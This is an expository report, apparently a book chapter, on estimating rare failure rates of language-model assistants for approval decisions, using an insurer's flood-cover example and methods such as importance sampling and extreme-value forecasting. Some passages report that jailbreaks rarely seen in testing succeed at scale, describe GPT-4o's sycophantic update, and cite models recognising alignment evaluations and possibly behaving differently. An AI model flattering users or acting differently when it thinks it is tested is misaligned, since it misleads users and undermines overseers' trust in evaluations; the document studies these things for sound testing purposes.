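- Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 86% of its errors on a recipe problem when the ratio contained one cup of water. It tended to insert a needless conversion from cups to teaspoons.
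- OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors on a juggling problem when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case it worked out two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its errors on a harvest problem when the field measured 35 units.

The fraction 2/7 was one of 31 that could fill the blank, so about 3% of the problems produced 82% of the failures. Nobody would have guessed 2/7 in advance. However, the researchers counted a failure only when the most common of several answers was wrong, which filters out occasional slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently. The failures became more concentrated as the researchers took more answers per problem.

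### Importance sampling

When failures cluster like this, it is wasteful to test every kind of input equally. Importance sampling means sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then reweighting the results to recover the true failure rate. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. After n tests, the estimate of the failure rate is

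p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Each failure is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), the probability of its input in use divided by its probability in the test. The test draws x with probability Q(x), which cancels the Q(x) in the denominator, so on average the sum equals the total of P(x)f(x) over all inputs, which is the true failure rate. This holds only if Q(x) is above zero for every input on which the system can fail.

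Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the insurer's requests involves an old type of flood policy, and all the false confirmations come from these. To produce an overall rate of 1 in 200,000, the assistant must get 1 in 200 of them wrong. The insurer tests 10,000 requests, half about old flood policies and half about everything else. It can expect 25 false confirmations among the 5,000 about old policies. Those requests are 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure gets a weight of 1/500:

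p̂ = (25 × 1/500) / 10,000 = 0.000005

The estimated rate of false confirmations is 1 in 200,000, which matches the true rate, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 7 in a million. An ordinary random sample of 10,000 requests would probably contain no false confirmations, and the insurer would have to test 5 million requests to find 25.

The saving depends on the insurer having concentrated the test on the requests that produce the errors. Suppose a fifth of the false confirmations come from requests outside the old policies. The half of the test covering those requests would have only a 1 in 200 chance of containing a false confirmation. The insurer would typically find 20 errors among the old policies and estimate 4 in a million instead of 5. If most of the errors were outside the old policies, the estimate would be far too low, and the interval around it would still be misleadingly narrow.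 If the test did find an error there, that error would get a weight of about 2 and push the estimate to about 40 times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but nothing in the results of a single test would show that it had missed part of the problem.

The insurer must also know how often real requests involve the old policies. If the share is 1 in 500 instead of the assumed 1 in 1,000, the true failure rate is twice the estimate.

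### The cross-entropy method

Kim and colleagues did not know beforehand which numbers would cause trouble, so they used a procedure that learns where to sample. The ideal test would draw nothing but failures, each as often as it occurs relative to the others in real use. Every failure would then get the same weight, equal to the failure rate itself, and one test would reveal the answer. Nobody can build that test without already knowing the failures. The cross-entropy method approaches it step by step (cross-entropy is a measure of how badly one distribution matches another):

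1. Draw each value of each blank with equal probability.
2. Run the model on a batch of problems and record which ones it gets wrong.
3. For each blank, calculate the share of failures that each value accounts for. Weight every failure by P/Q, so that values the test already favours do not count for too much.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. If the batch contained no failures, leave them as they are.
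5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until ten batches are complete.
6. Mix the result with the original distribution, giving the original a weight of between 10% and 50%.
7. Draw the final sample from this mixture and apply the formula for importance sampling.

The fraction 2/7, for example, starts with a probability of about 3%. If it accounts for 82% of the failures in every batch, its probability rises to 11% after the first round and 55% after the tenth. Mixing in 10% of the original distribution lowers it to about 50%. The mixing also ensures that every problem can still be sampled and that no weight exceeds ten, which limits how much a failure on a rarely sampled problem can distort the estimate.

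For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the harvest problem, this procedure needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling to produce an equally narrow confidence interval. This is by far the largest reduction Kim and colleagues report, and they obtained it when they took the majority of 16 answers to each problem. With a majority of four, the procedure needed almost as many tests as uniform sampling on the same problem, and no other combination of model and problem gave more than about a 17-fold reduction. An insurer whose customers see only one answer should expect a smaller reduction, because the researchers warn that the method may work less well on intermittent errors.

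The more precise estimates can still distinguish between models that look equally good. On a problem about fish, all three models answered more than 99.9% of versions correctly, but Qwen's estimated failure rate was 0.061%, against 0.033% for Gemini and 0.025% for gpt-oss. Whether a difference that small matters depends on how many people will use the system and how serious an error would be.

These experiments also had two advantages that the insurer lacks. Kim and colleagues knew the whole input space because they had written the list of values for each blank, whereas the insurer's customers do not choose their questions from a list. They also had a formula for the right answer to each problem, so grading required no judgment. The insurer could partly reproduce these advantages by building templates from its contract database, with blanks for the type of policy, the cause of damage and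 the kind of building, and checking each reply about cover against the contract. Its estimate would then apply only to questions that fit the templates, and not to those from customers who describe their warehouse in an unexpected way.

The method changes its sampling probabilities only if a failure appears, and at the insurer's rate, a first batch of 10,000 requests has about a 5% chance of containing a false confirmation. When Kim and colleagues took the majority of eight answers, gpt-oss made no errors on four of the nine problems and Gemini made none on five. The researchers give an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million for such cases, which is slightly too high to rule out the insurer's rate of five per million. The bound may be too low, because the million draws behind it reuse stored answers to about 100,000 problems and so contain less information than a million fresh tests.

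The procedure also learns each blank separately. It will find both values if one combination of values causes the failures, but if several unrelated combinations do, it will run many tests on harmless mixtures of them.

### Sampling from a modified model

Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a single input. Angell and colleagues sample from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Anyone with access to the two models' token probabilities can calculate both probabilities.

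In a simplified case, the modified model gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 5,000 times as likely under the modified model as under the original. The estimate is

(250 × 1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would reveal nothing about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. They also tested the method on invented facts and flattery in reply to harmless questions, and it helped most where the unwanted answers were rarest. An invented fact is much closer to a false confirmation of cover than a dangerous instruction is. But the researchers used only 20 questions for each trait, chosen because they tend to lead a model astray, and relied on another language model as judge.

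The newest check on this approach is *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026). It measured 41 failure rates directly, some of them from hundreds of thousands of answers, and compared the results with estimates that required less computation. The failures were security flaws in short pieces of computer code, which a program could detect reliably. When a failure could take only one form, importance sampling was the most accurate method, typically within about 20% of the direct count. When failures could take several forms, its estimates were sometimes badly wrong. In one case the modified model never wrote the versions of the flaw that the original model produced, and the estimate was about an eightieth of the true rate. Its 95% interval was narrow but excluded the direct count, running from 0.8% to 2% of it.

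Reichherzer and colleagues' own method also samples from a modified model, but extrapolates from that model's failures to the original model's rate. It produced 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three of the direct measurement, at rates down to a few in 100,000, using about 1,000 labelled answers per batch. Its worst estimate was about an eighth of the true rate. Pernice and Aranguri use a related extrapolation to identify which harmful prompts a model will occasionally obey, with up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. In their tests, the logarithm of the failure rate followed a nearly straight line between the modified model and the original, but they have no theory that guarantees this and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

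The assistant could falsely confirm cover in many ways, such as by misreading an exclusion, confusing two addresses or relying on an expired policy. A modified model that often misreads exclusions would provide little information about the other mistakes. The insurer cannot run these methods itself, because they need token probabilities from both the original and the modified model, and usually the weights. Its supplier could run them if the insurer provided the questions and a way to judge the answers.

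Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their queries 25 times each, without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful answers. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the typical change, and ordinary sampling can't confirm a figure as low as 1 in a million. But a probability of 19% is easy to check, and when the researchers sampled from the rewordings they had rated most dangerous, harmful answers appeared sooner. A tester therefore has to consider the whole range of requests.

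### Forecasting from the highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small test to predict how a model will behave across a much larger number of requests. They start from each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a bad answer, which can be informative even if the query never produces a failure in the test. A query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a bad answer is more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance, although testing either one once will usually produce no failure.

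The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as the number of queries grows, because a larger sample is likelier to include an unusually dangerous query. To find the pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Higher probabilities get higher scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the far end follows a simple rule. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

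ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line, and the researchers fit a and b to the ten highest test scores. They then extend the line to where S equals 1/n to find the score that about one query in n should exceed. They convert that score back into a probability to get the forecast for n queries.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by a constant. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 100 million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the forecast is as follows.

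| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that about one query will exceed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A model that almost never fails in the test could therefore receive a query on which it fails 10% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the few values it is based on. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 100,000, the same calculation would give about 1% for 100,000 queries instead of 10%. Jones and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by using ten points instead of two, but they acknowledge that chance differences between test sets affect the result.

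They tested the method on Claude models, using another model to write queries about how to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the combinations of test size and forecast size they tried, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

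Whether a factor of ten is good enough depends on the decision. An estimate within a factor of ten of the insurer's five rare errors a year could be anything from one every two years to 50 a year, or from $500,000 to $50 million. That might be enough to refuse approval, but hardly enough to set a premium. The forecasts of the highest probability also do not directly answer the insurer's question, which concerns how many failures all the requests together will cause. Jones and colleagues made separate forecasts of the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single answer:

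1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that query i elicits the failure. The chance that at least one query elicits it can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of this chance were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Repeated sampling cannot measure probabilities as low as 1 in 100 million, so for most of these tests the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities. This calculation leaves out the many other sentences in which a model can give the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for key words. The forecasts remained accurate, and were correct in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would draw a harmful answer more than half the time.

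Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. A cold current below the deepest measurement would not show up in that pattern, which suggests how the method can fail.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this weakness mathematically. It finds that the forecasts tend to be too high, which is the safer direction, when the scores follow a single smooth pattern. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time, whereas even a perfect estimate of the level that one query in n exceeds would fall below the actual maximum in about 63% of samples of n queries. But the forecasts can be too low when the test set misses a distinct group of inputs that fail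 for their own reason.

If such a group makes up 1 in 30,000 requests, a test of 900 requests has a 97% chance of missing it entirely, while a test of 90,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one request from it. If the test misses the group, the ten highest scores all come from other requests, and no line fitted to them can reveal the group. The insurer's obsolete clause is an extreme case. If the assistant always misreads it and never fails otherwise, the other requests show no trend towards failure that could be extrapolated.

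Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. At first this tended to make models more predictable by making them worse, so the researchers blocked any training signal that would raise a task's risk. In two small experiments, one with a language model guarding a password and one with a program finding its way through a grid, the revised training reduced forecast errors without harming performance on the main task. The researchers have not yet shown that it does the same for a general-purpose assistant. They also looked at four measures taken from a million real chatbot conversations, including the length and toxicity of replies. Extreme values behaved very differently across the measures, so a straight line that fits one kind of failure may not fit another.

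Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, which would not hold if the inputs changed or were hostile. Angell and colleagues made the same assumption when they used 30% of their reworded queries to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%. The prediction was close, but they had split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original query would have had versions in both groups. This made the worst case much easier to predict than a model's responses to questions unlike any in the test.

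### Proven lower bounds

All the estimates so far can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues calculate a figure that cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree, in which each branch adds a token and each complete path has a known probability. They search the tree for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. If they find three, with probabilities of 1, 2 and 4 in 10 million, the probability of a harmful answer is at least 7 in 10 million, because any harmful answers the search missed can only raise the total.

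The search uses the model's internal activations to decide which branches to follow, so it needs white-box access. Unlike importance sampling, it remains valid even if those activations are misleading. A badly guided search finds fewer harmful answers, so its figure is lower and less useful but still correct.

In one experiment with a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers within a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, which gave a 95% interval of zero to 5.2% for the probability of a harmful answer. With the same budget, the search proved that this probability was at least 4.25 in 10 million. This shows that the danger exists, and the search also produces harmful answers that developers can use to improve the model. The search does not show that the danger is small, because both results are consistent with a true probability of 4.25 in 10 million or one more than 100,000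 times as high.

A lower bound can therefore justify refusing approval but never granting it. Suppose one standard question about flood cover makes up 1% of the insurer's requests, and a search proves that the assistant answers it wrongly at least once in 5,000 times. That question alone would cause at least 2 false confirmations per million requests, with an expected cost of at least $2 million a year. An insurer with a limit of one per million could reject the assistant without further testing. If the search had found nothing, the lower bound would be zero, which is a valid lower bound for every system and so gives no reason to approve this one.

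In principle, the same arithmetic can prove an upper bound on the failure probability, which is 1 minus the total probability of the acceptable answers found. To prove a failure probability below 1 in a million, however, the search would have to find acceptable answers with a total probability above 99.9999%. A model can phrase a correct reply about flood cover in so many ways that no search could find enough of them.

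The search also depends on how the judge treats unfinished answers. Nazeri and colleagues count every continuation of a harmful partial answer as harmful. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, which a later apology does not undo, but less sense for the insurer, because an assistant that writes "you are covered" may correct itself in the next sentence. The insurer would have to judge complete replies, which makes the search longer.

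The insurer could avoid much of this difficulty by allowing only three replies to questions about cover, "yes", "no" and "ask an employee", each a single token. Someone with access to the token probabilities could read off the exact chance of a wrong "yes" for any given request, without sampling. This works only if the model answers immediately, because if it reasons first, the probability of "yes" depends on which of countless possible chains of reasoning it writes. Exact probabilities for every request in the test would also not reveal an error caused by an obsolete clause that none of those requests contained.

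## When test cases do not match real use

All the calculations so far assume that the requests in the test resemble the ones customers will send. If they don't, the insurer can test millions of requests, judge every reply correctly and still get the wrong failure rate.

### The operational profile

The operational profile is the distribution of inputs a system will receive in real use. For the insurer, it consists of every kind of request customers send and how often they send each one. Software engineers have used such profiles since the 1980s to make tests realistic. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models.

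Let P(x) be the probability of request x in real use, and r(x) the probability that the assistant fails on it. The failure rate is

p = Σₓ P(x) · r(x)

If the test draws its requests from a different distribution, T(x), its result will on average be off by

Σₓ [T(x) − P(x)] · r(x)

The number of tests does not appear in this expression, so testing more requests makes the result less random but does not change this error. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that more observations do not correct a biased judge either.

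The old flood policies from the importance-sampling example show how large the error can get. They account for 1 in 1,000 requests, the assistant wrongly confirms cover in 1 of 200 of them, and it never makes that mistake elsewhere, so the overall rate is 5 per million. The insurer tests a random sample of last year's requests, of which 0.1% concern old policies. Then a river floods a district where many customers still hold these policies, and their share of requests rises to 5%. The rate of false confirmations becomes

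0.05 × 1/200 = 0.00025

or 250 per million. If the share stayed that high for a year, the error would cost the insurer $250 million instead of $5 million. The table shows what tests of different sizes on last year's requests would typically find.

| Requests tested | False confirmations in a typical test | 95% upper bound, per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 300 |
| 1 million | 5 | 10.5 |
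| 10 million | 50 | 6.3 |

Only the smallest test has an upper bound above the new rate of 250. The larger tests produce precise estimates for last year's customers, so an insurer that relied on them would be more confident but less accurate about the new rate.

Two large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States drew respondents who did not represent the adult population. By May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses, overestimated it by 14 points. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports both errors, measured against data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). With sampling error alone, 250,000 responses would have given a margin of error of about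 0.2 points. A random sample of ten people would typically be off by about 16 points.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the designers of one of the surveys, agreed that big surveys are no panacea, but objected that the analysis ignored sources of error other than biased sampling, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. Whatever its cause, the error came to light because the CDC had separate figures, whereas the insurer has no separate count of false confirmations to compare with its test results.

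An organization can prepare for a change in the mix of requests by recording its test results separately for each kind. If it finds 25 false confirmations in 5,000 test requests about old policies, it can multiply that 0.5% rate by the share of real requests it thinks might concern old policies. When nobody can defend a precise share, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible mixes. If old policies account for 0.1% to 5% of requests, the expected number of false confirmations about them is 5 to 250 per million requests.

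Two buyers of the same model can get very different results, depending on what they ask it. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked 90% of their questions from the first set and 10% from the second would get about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%. Lu and colleagues likewise found that scores on workplace tasks ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.

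Testing the right mix of topics may not be enough, because wording also affects accuracy. In an experiment that Zhao describes, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That result doesn't show how often people will encounter the problem, which depends on the formats they use.

Many test sets were not meant to match an operational profile. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which uses difficult cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, which imitates expected use to estimate how often the system will fail. Benchmarks made of deliberately hard questions are a form of debug testing. They are useful for improving a system, but the insurer cannot use them to estimate the system's future failure rate.

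### Users and products change

A test set that matches the operational profile on launch day will gradually stop matching it. Researchers call a change in the inputs between testing and use "distribution shift". For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier.

Launching a system can change the mix of cases it receives. Customers may ask the insurer's assistant questions at midnight that they would never have phoned to ask. If the insurer closes its phone line, the assistant will also get the difficult cases that employees used to handle.

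The system also changes, and an insurer that rents its model will not see every change. Zhao includes even the routing of requests between servers in what a test covers, so a change in routing may require a new assessment.

A lot can go wrong with an AI system without a new model, as Anthropic found in the summer of 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published that September, describes three faults in the way it ran its Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted while using the programming tool.

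The other two faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The other sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

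Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups of users. Its evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and partly because the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints prompted an investigation in late August, and Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, a month after the fault began. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

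A company's July test results for Sonnet 4, though accurate at the time, would have been out of date by the end of August because the service had changed. How much it had changed also depended on where the company bought it. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform but affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI, so two buyers with identical test results could have received quite different service.

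### Hostile users

An average failure rate describes risk well only when users choose their requests without regard to whether the system will fail. Someone who wants it to fail will look for requests that make it fail.

Imagine a strange wording that makes the insurer's assistant confirm flood cover 20% of the time, and that ordinary customers use once in 100 million requests. It adds almost nothing to the failure rate. But a person who finds it can use it again and again, and the chance of at least one false confirmation in k tries is

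1 − (1 − 0.2)ᵏ

which reaches 89% after ten tries. Such wordings may well exist, judging by how much rewording a query changed the results of Angell and colleagues.

Attackers can also make far more attempts than testers. Jones and colleagues describe a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that seems useless after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million attempts in real use. If the success rate were 1 in 500,000, for example, 5,000 test attempts would have a 1% chance of revealing the jailbreak, while a million attempts after release would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Once a technique works, its inventor can publish it, and its use can become common.

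Zhao therefore treats security as a separate question from reliability and analyzes who might attack and how. The owner of an uninsured warehouse has a reason to want written confirmation of flood cover. To judge the risk, the insurer needs to know how much effort it takes to extract a false confirmation and how much one would be worth. The insurer could pay people to try, although a week of failed attempts by ten testers would be modest evidence about what thousands of customers could manage in a year. It could also remove the reward, for instance by having confirmations of cover come only from the contract database.

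### One flaw in every copy

An insurer's AI assistant uses the same model and prompt in every conversation, so if it misreads a flood clause, everyone who asks about that clause may be misinformed. If one of the insurer's 200 employees misreads the clause, only that employee's customers get the wrong answer.

This can change the insurer's risk even when the average number of errors stays the same. If errors were independent and averaged five false confirmations a year, the yearly count would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, and a year with 20 or more would come about once in 3 million years. Suppose instead that the assistant normally never makes the error, but in one year out of 20 a faulty update causes 100 of them before anyone notices. The average is still five a year, but the errors now cost $100 million in one year out of 20 and nothing in the others.

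The variance of the number of failures K in n requests is

Var(K) = n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where p is the failure rate and ρ is the average correlation between the results of two requests. The term in square brackets has the same form as the one that reduced the effective sample size of a test with related cases. In the example of the faulty update, ρ is only about 0.00009, far too small for an ordinary test to detect. Over a million requests, however, it multiplies the variance by about 95 and raises the standard deviation from 2.2 to about 22.

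To learn how often updates go wrong, the insurer has to count updates, each of which is a single observation. Running more test cases on the current version doesn't help, because they all test the same update. After 12 updates without a bad one, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next is bad is still 22%. A bad update may also affect other insurers that rent the same model. A reinsurer, which insures insurers and relies on their losses being spread out, could then receive claims from all of them at once.

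OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI says the update's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's evaluations for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on 28 April it began a full withdrawal that took about 24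 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of the changes was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

The A/B tests probably missed the flaw because they measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Unrepresentative requests are an unlikely cause, since the requests came from real users. Matching the operational profile is useful only if the judge can recognise the failure. OpenAI's safety evaluations didn't make up for this, because the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while this flaw affected users who meant no harm.

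The testers were right to be uneasy, but OpenAI does not report how many launches went well despite similar unease. The case is therefore weak evidence that such impressions are reliable in general. It is stronger evidence that they are a reason to delay a launch and write a test for the suspected behaviour. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release evaluations and committed to blocking launches over problems of this kind even when the A/B results are good.

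### Long tasks

A test of single answers is also a poor guide to work that takes many steps. If the insurer let its assistant process whole claims, it might read dozens of documents, look up contracts, write to the customer and calculate a payment. With 500 steps and a 0.1% chance of an error at each, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

if the errors are independent. An assistant that gets 99.9% of single answers right would make a mistake in about two claims out of five.

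| Steps in the task | Chance of an error at 0.1% per step | Chance of an error at 0.01% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 500 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of an error below 1% over 500 steps, the insurer would need an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 per step. Demonstrating that rate would take about 150,000 error-free steps, by the rule of three.

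The 39% is the chance of making a mistake, which can be very different from the chance of ending with a wrong result. Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the assistant noticed and corrected nine errors out of ten, only about 5% of claims would still contain one. But one mistake can also cause others. If the assistant misreads the date of a flood at step 20, every later step that uses the date may be wrong. In a long task, the assistant works from a history it has partly written itself, including any errors, whereas a test of single answers starts from a history the tester prepared.

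No simple formula can determine which effect is stronger. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because the steps of a long task depend on one another through the system's memory and tools.

The insurer can avoid the problem by testing whole claims and judging the results. If 300 claims in a row turn out right, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1% per claim, and the insurer needs no assumption about how errors at different steps are related. At 500 steps per claim, this is the same 150,000 steps as before. But the insurer must define where a task starts and ends. In Zhao's example of a billing dispute, a conversation begins with a new request and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is transferred to an employee or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a set length. Testers must also agree on whether a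 transfer counts as a failure, or they will report different failure rates for the same behaviour.

### Tests built from real traffic

Much of the mismatch comes from testers inventing the inputs, so an obvious remedy is to use messages people have really sent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a way to test a new model on recent conversations with an earlier one. The researchers remove details that could identify the users, cut each conversation off just before one of the earlier model's replies, and have the new model write that reply instead. They then search the new replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often each known kind will occur. After release, OpenAI can check these forecasts by making the same measurements on real traffic.

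For GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of misbehaviour would rise or fall 92% of the time, among those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from a set of deliberately challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting a rate, and the insurer would need the rate. Still, the comparison is good evidence that realistic inputs make a test more useful.

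Tests built from real conversations may also be harder for a model to tell apart from ordinary use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that models can sometimes recognise hand-written prompts as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which would make the result a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The UK AI Security Institute, which published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

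Of the four mismatches, real traffic does most about changes in users and products, provided that the conversations are recent and the insurer repeats the test after each change. It largely leaves the other three:

- **Hostile users** will adapt to the new model after its release, so their best attempts are not in the old conversations.
- **Shared flaws** will still reach every customer at once. Replaying conversations before an update can catch a flaw in the new model if the judge looks for it, but not a server fault that begins a month later.
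- **Long tasks** need more than one new reply. What the customer writes next, and what the tools return, depends on that reply, so the rest of the old conversation no longer applies.

Real traffic does not make rare errors any easier to catch. Before its first launch, the insurer also has no conversations with the assistant to replay. It could use emails and transcripts of phone calls, though people may phrase things differently to a machine. Sheahan and Carroll ask whether public collections of chats can stand in for private ones, but those are unlikely to include many questions about this insurer's old flood policies. Even after launch the records will have gaps because, as Zhao points out, important groups of users may be small and voluntary feedback is selective. If last year was dry, the records will include hardly any requests from customers dealing with a flood. The insurer can write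 some of these requests itself and give them extra weight, but the result will then depend on its guess about how many such customers there will be.

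## What it means to understand a model's mechanism

After replaying old conversations, the insurer still has to guess how its assistant will answer questions that don't appear in them. Someone who knew how the assistant decides whether a policy covers a flood might not have to guess, because the assistant would use the same procedure for those questions. This is the main appeal of interpretability as grounds for approval. Its usefulness depends on how much of the procedure researchers can find, and on whether they can tell when they have found all of it.

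### A program that fails on one input in 4 billion

Suppose the insurer looks up cover with an ordinary program. It takes a policy number between 0 and 4,294,967,295, the range a computer can store in 32 bits, and works like this:

```
if policy_number is 3141592653:
    answer "covered"
otherwise:
    answer whatever the contract database says
```

Perhaps a developer added the first two lines to try something out and forgot to delete them. If that policy excludes floods, the program gives a wrong answer for one number in 4 billion. A test of 1 million random policy numbers has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that number, and a 95% chance would take about 13 billion numbers. Anyone who reads the code sees the fault in seconds. They also see that the program has no other fault of this kind. This matters more to an approver than finding the one fault, and no random sample can establish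 it.

A computer could try every policy number in about seven minutes at 10 million a second. If the program also took a claim number with as many possible values, trying every pair would take 58,000 years, but reading the code would still take seconds.

Reading code is a reliable way to find errors only if the reader knows what each line does. Java's standard absolute-value function gives the right answer for every 32-bit integer except −2,147,483,648. The correct answer is one more than the largest positive number that fits in 32 bits, so the function returns the negative number unchanged. Its code amounts to "if the number is negative, return minus the number", which looks correct to anyone who doesn't know how the machine stores numbers. An explanation can be right about everything it mentions and still miss a failure that arises at a lower level.

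### The argument for requiring understanding

The case for making approval depend on understanding rests on four claims:

- Tests cover only the inputs in the sample.
- A mechanism also determines the outputs for inputs nobody has tested.
- Researchers can find the mechanism.
- Researchers can show that their account of it is complete.

If all four are true, an approver who relies on test results alone lacks evidence that someone could have supplied, and it would be reasonable to insist on that evidence when an error could cost a million dollars. As with the lookup program, tests of a language model cover only a sample of requests, but its weights produce the answer to every request, including the ones nobody has tried. It is easy to find the lookup program's mechanism and know that nothing is missing, because the code is the whole mechanism and the reader can see where it ends. For a neural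 network, it is uncertain whether anyone can do either.

An approver doesn't always need a complete account of the model's mechanism, since one serious flaw is enough to refuse approval. Completeness matters when the insurer wants to approve the assistant on the grounds that it has no such flaw.

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) object to making evidence about a model's internals decisive. They accept that studying internals can expose failures that benchmarks miss, but argue that understanding the mechanism is unnecessary where someone can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody limits the system's use, monitors it or can withdraw it. They point out that hospitals authorise surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, relying on examinations, supervised practice, liability and records of outcomes.

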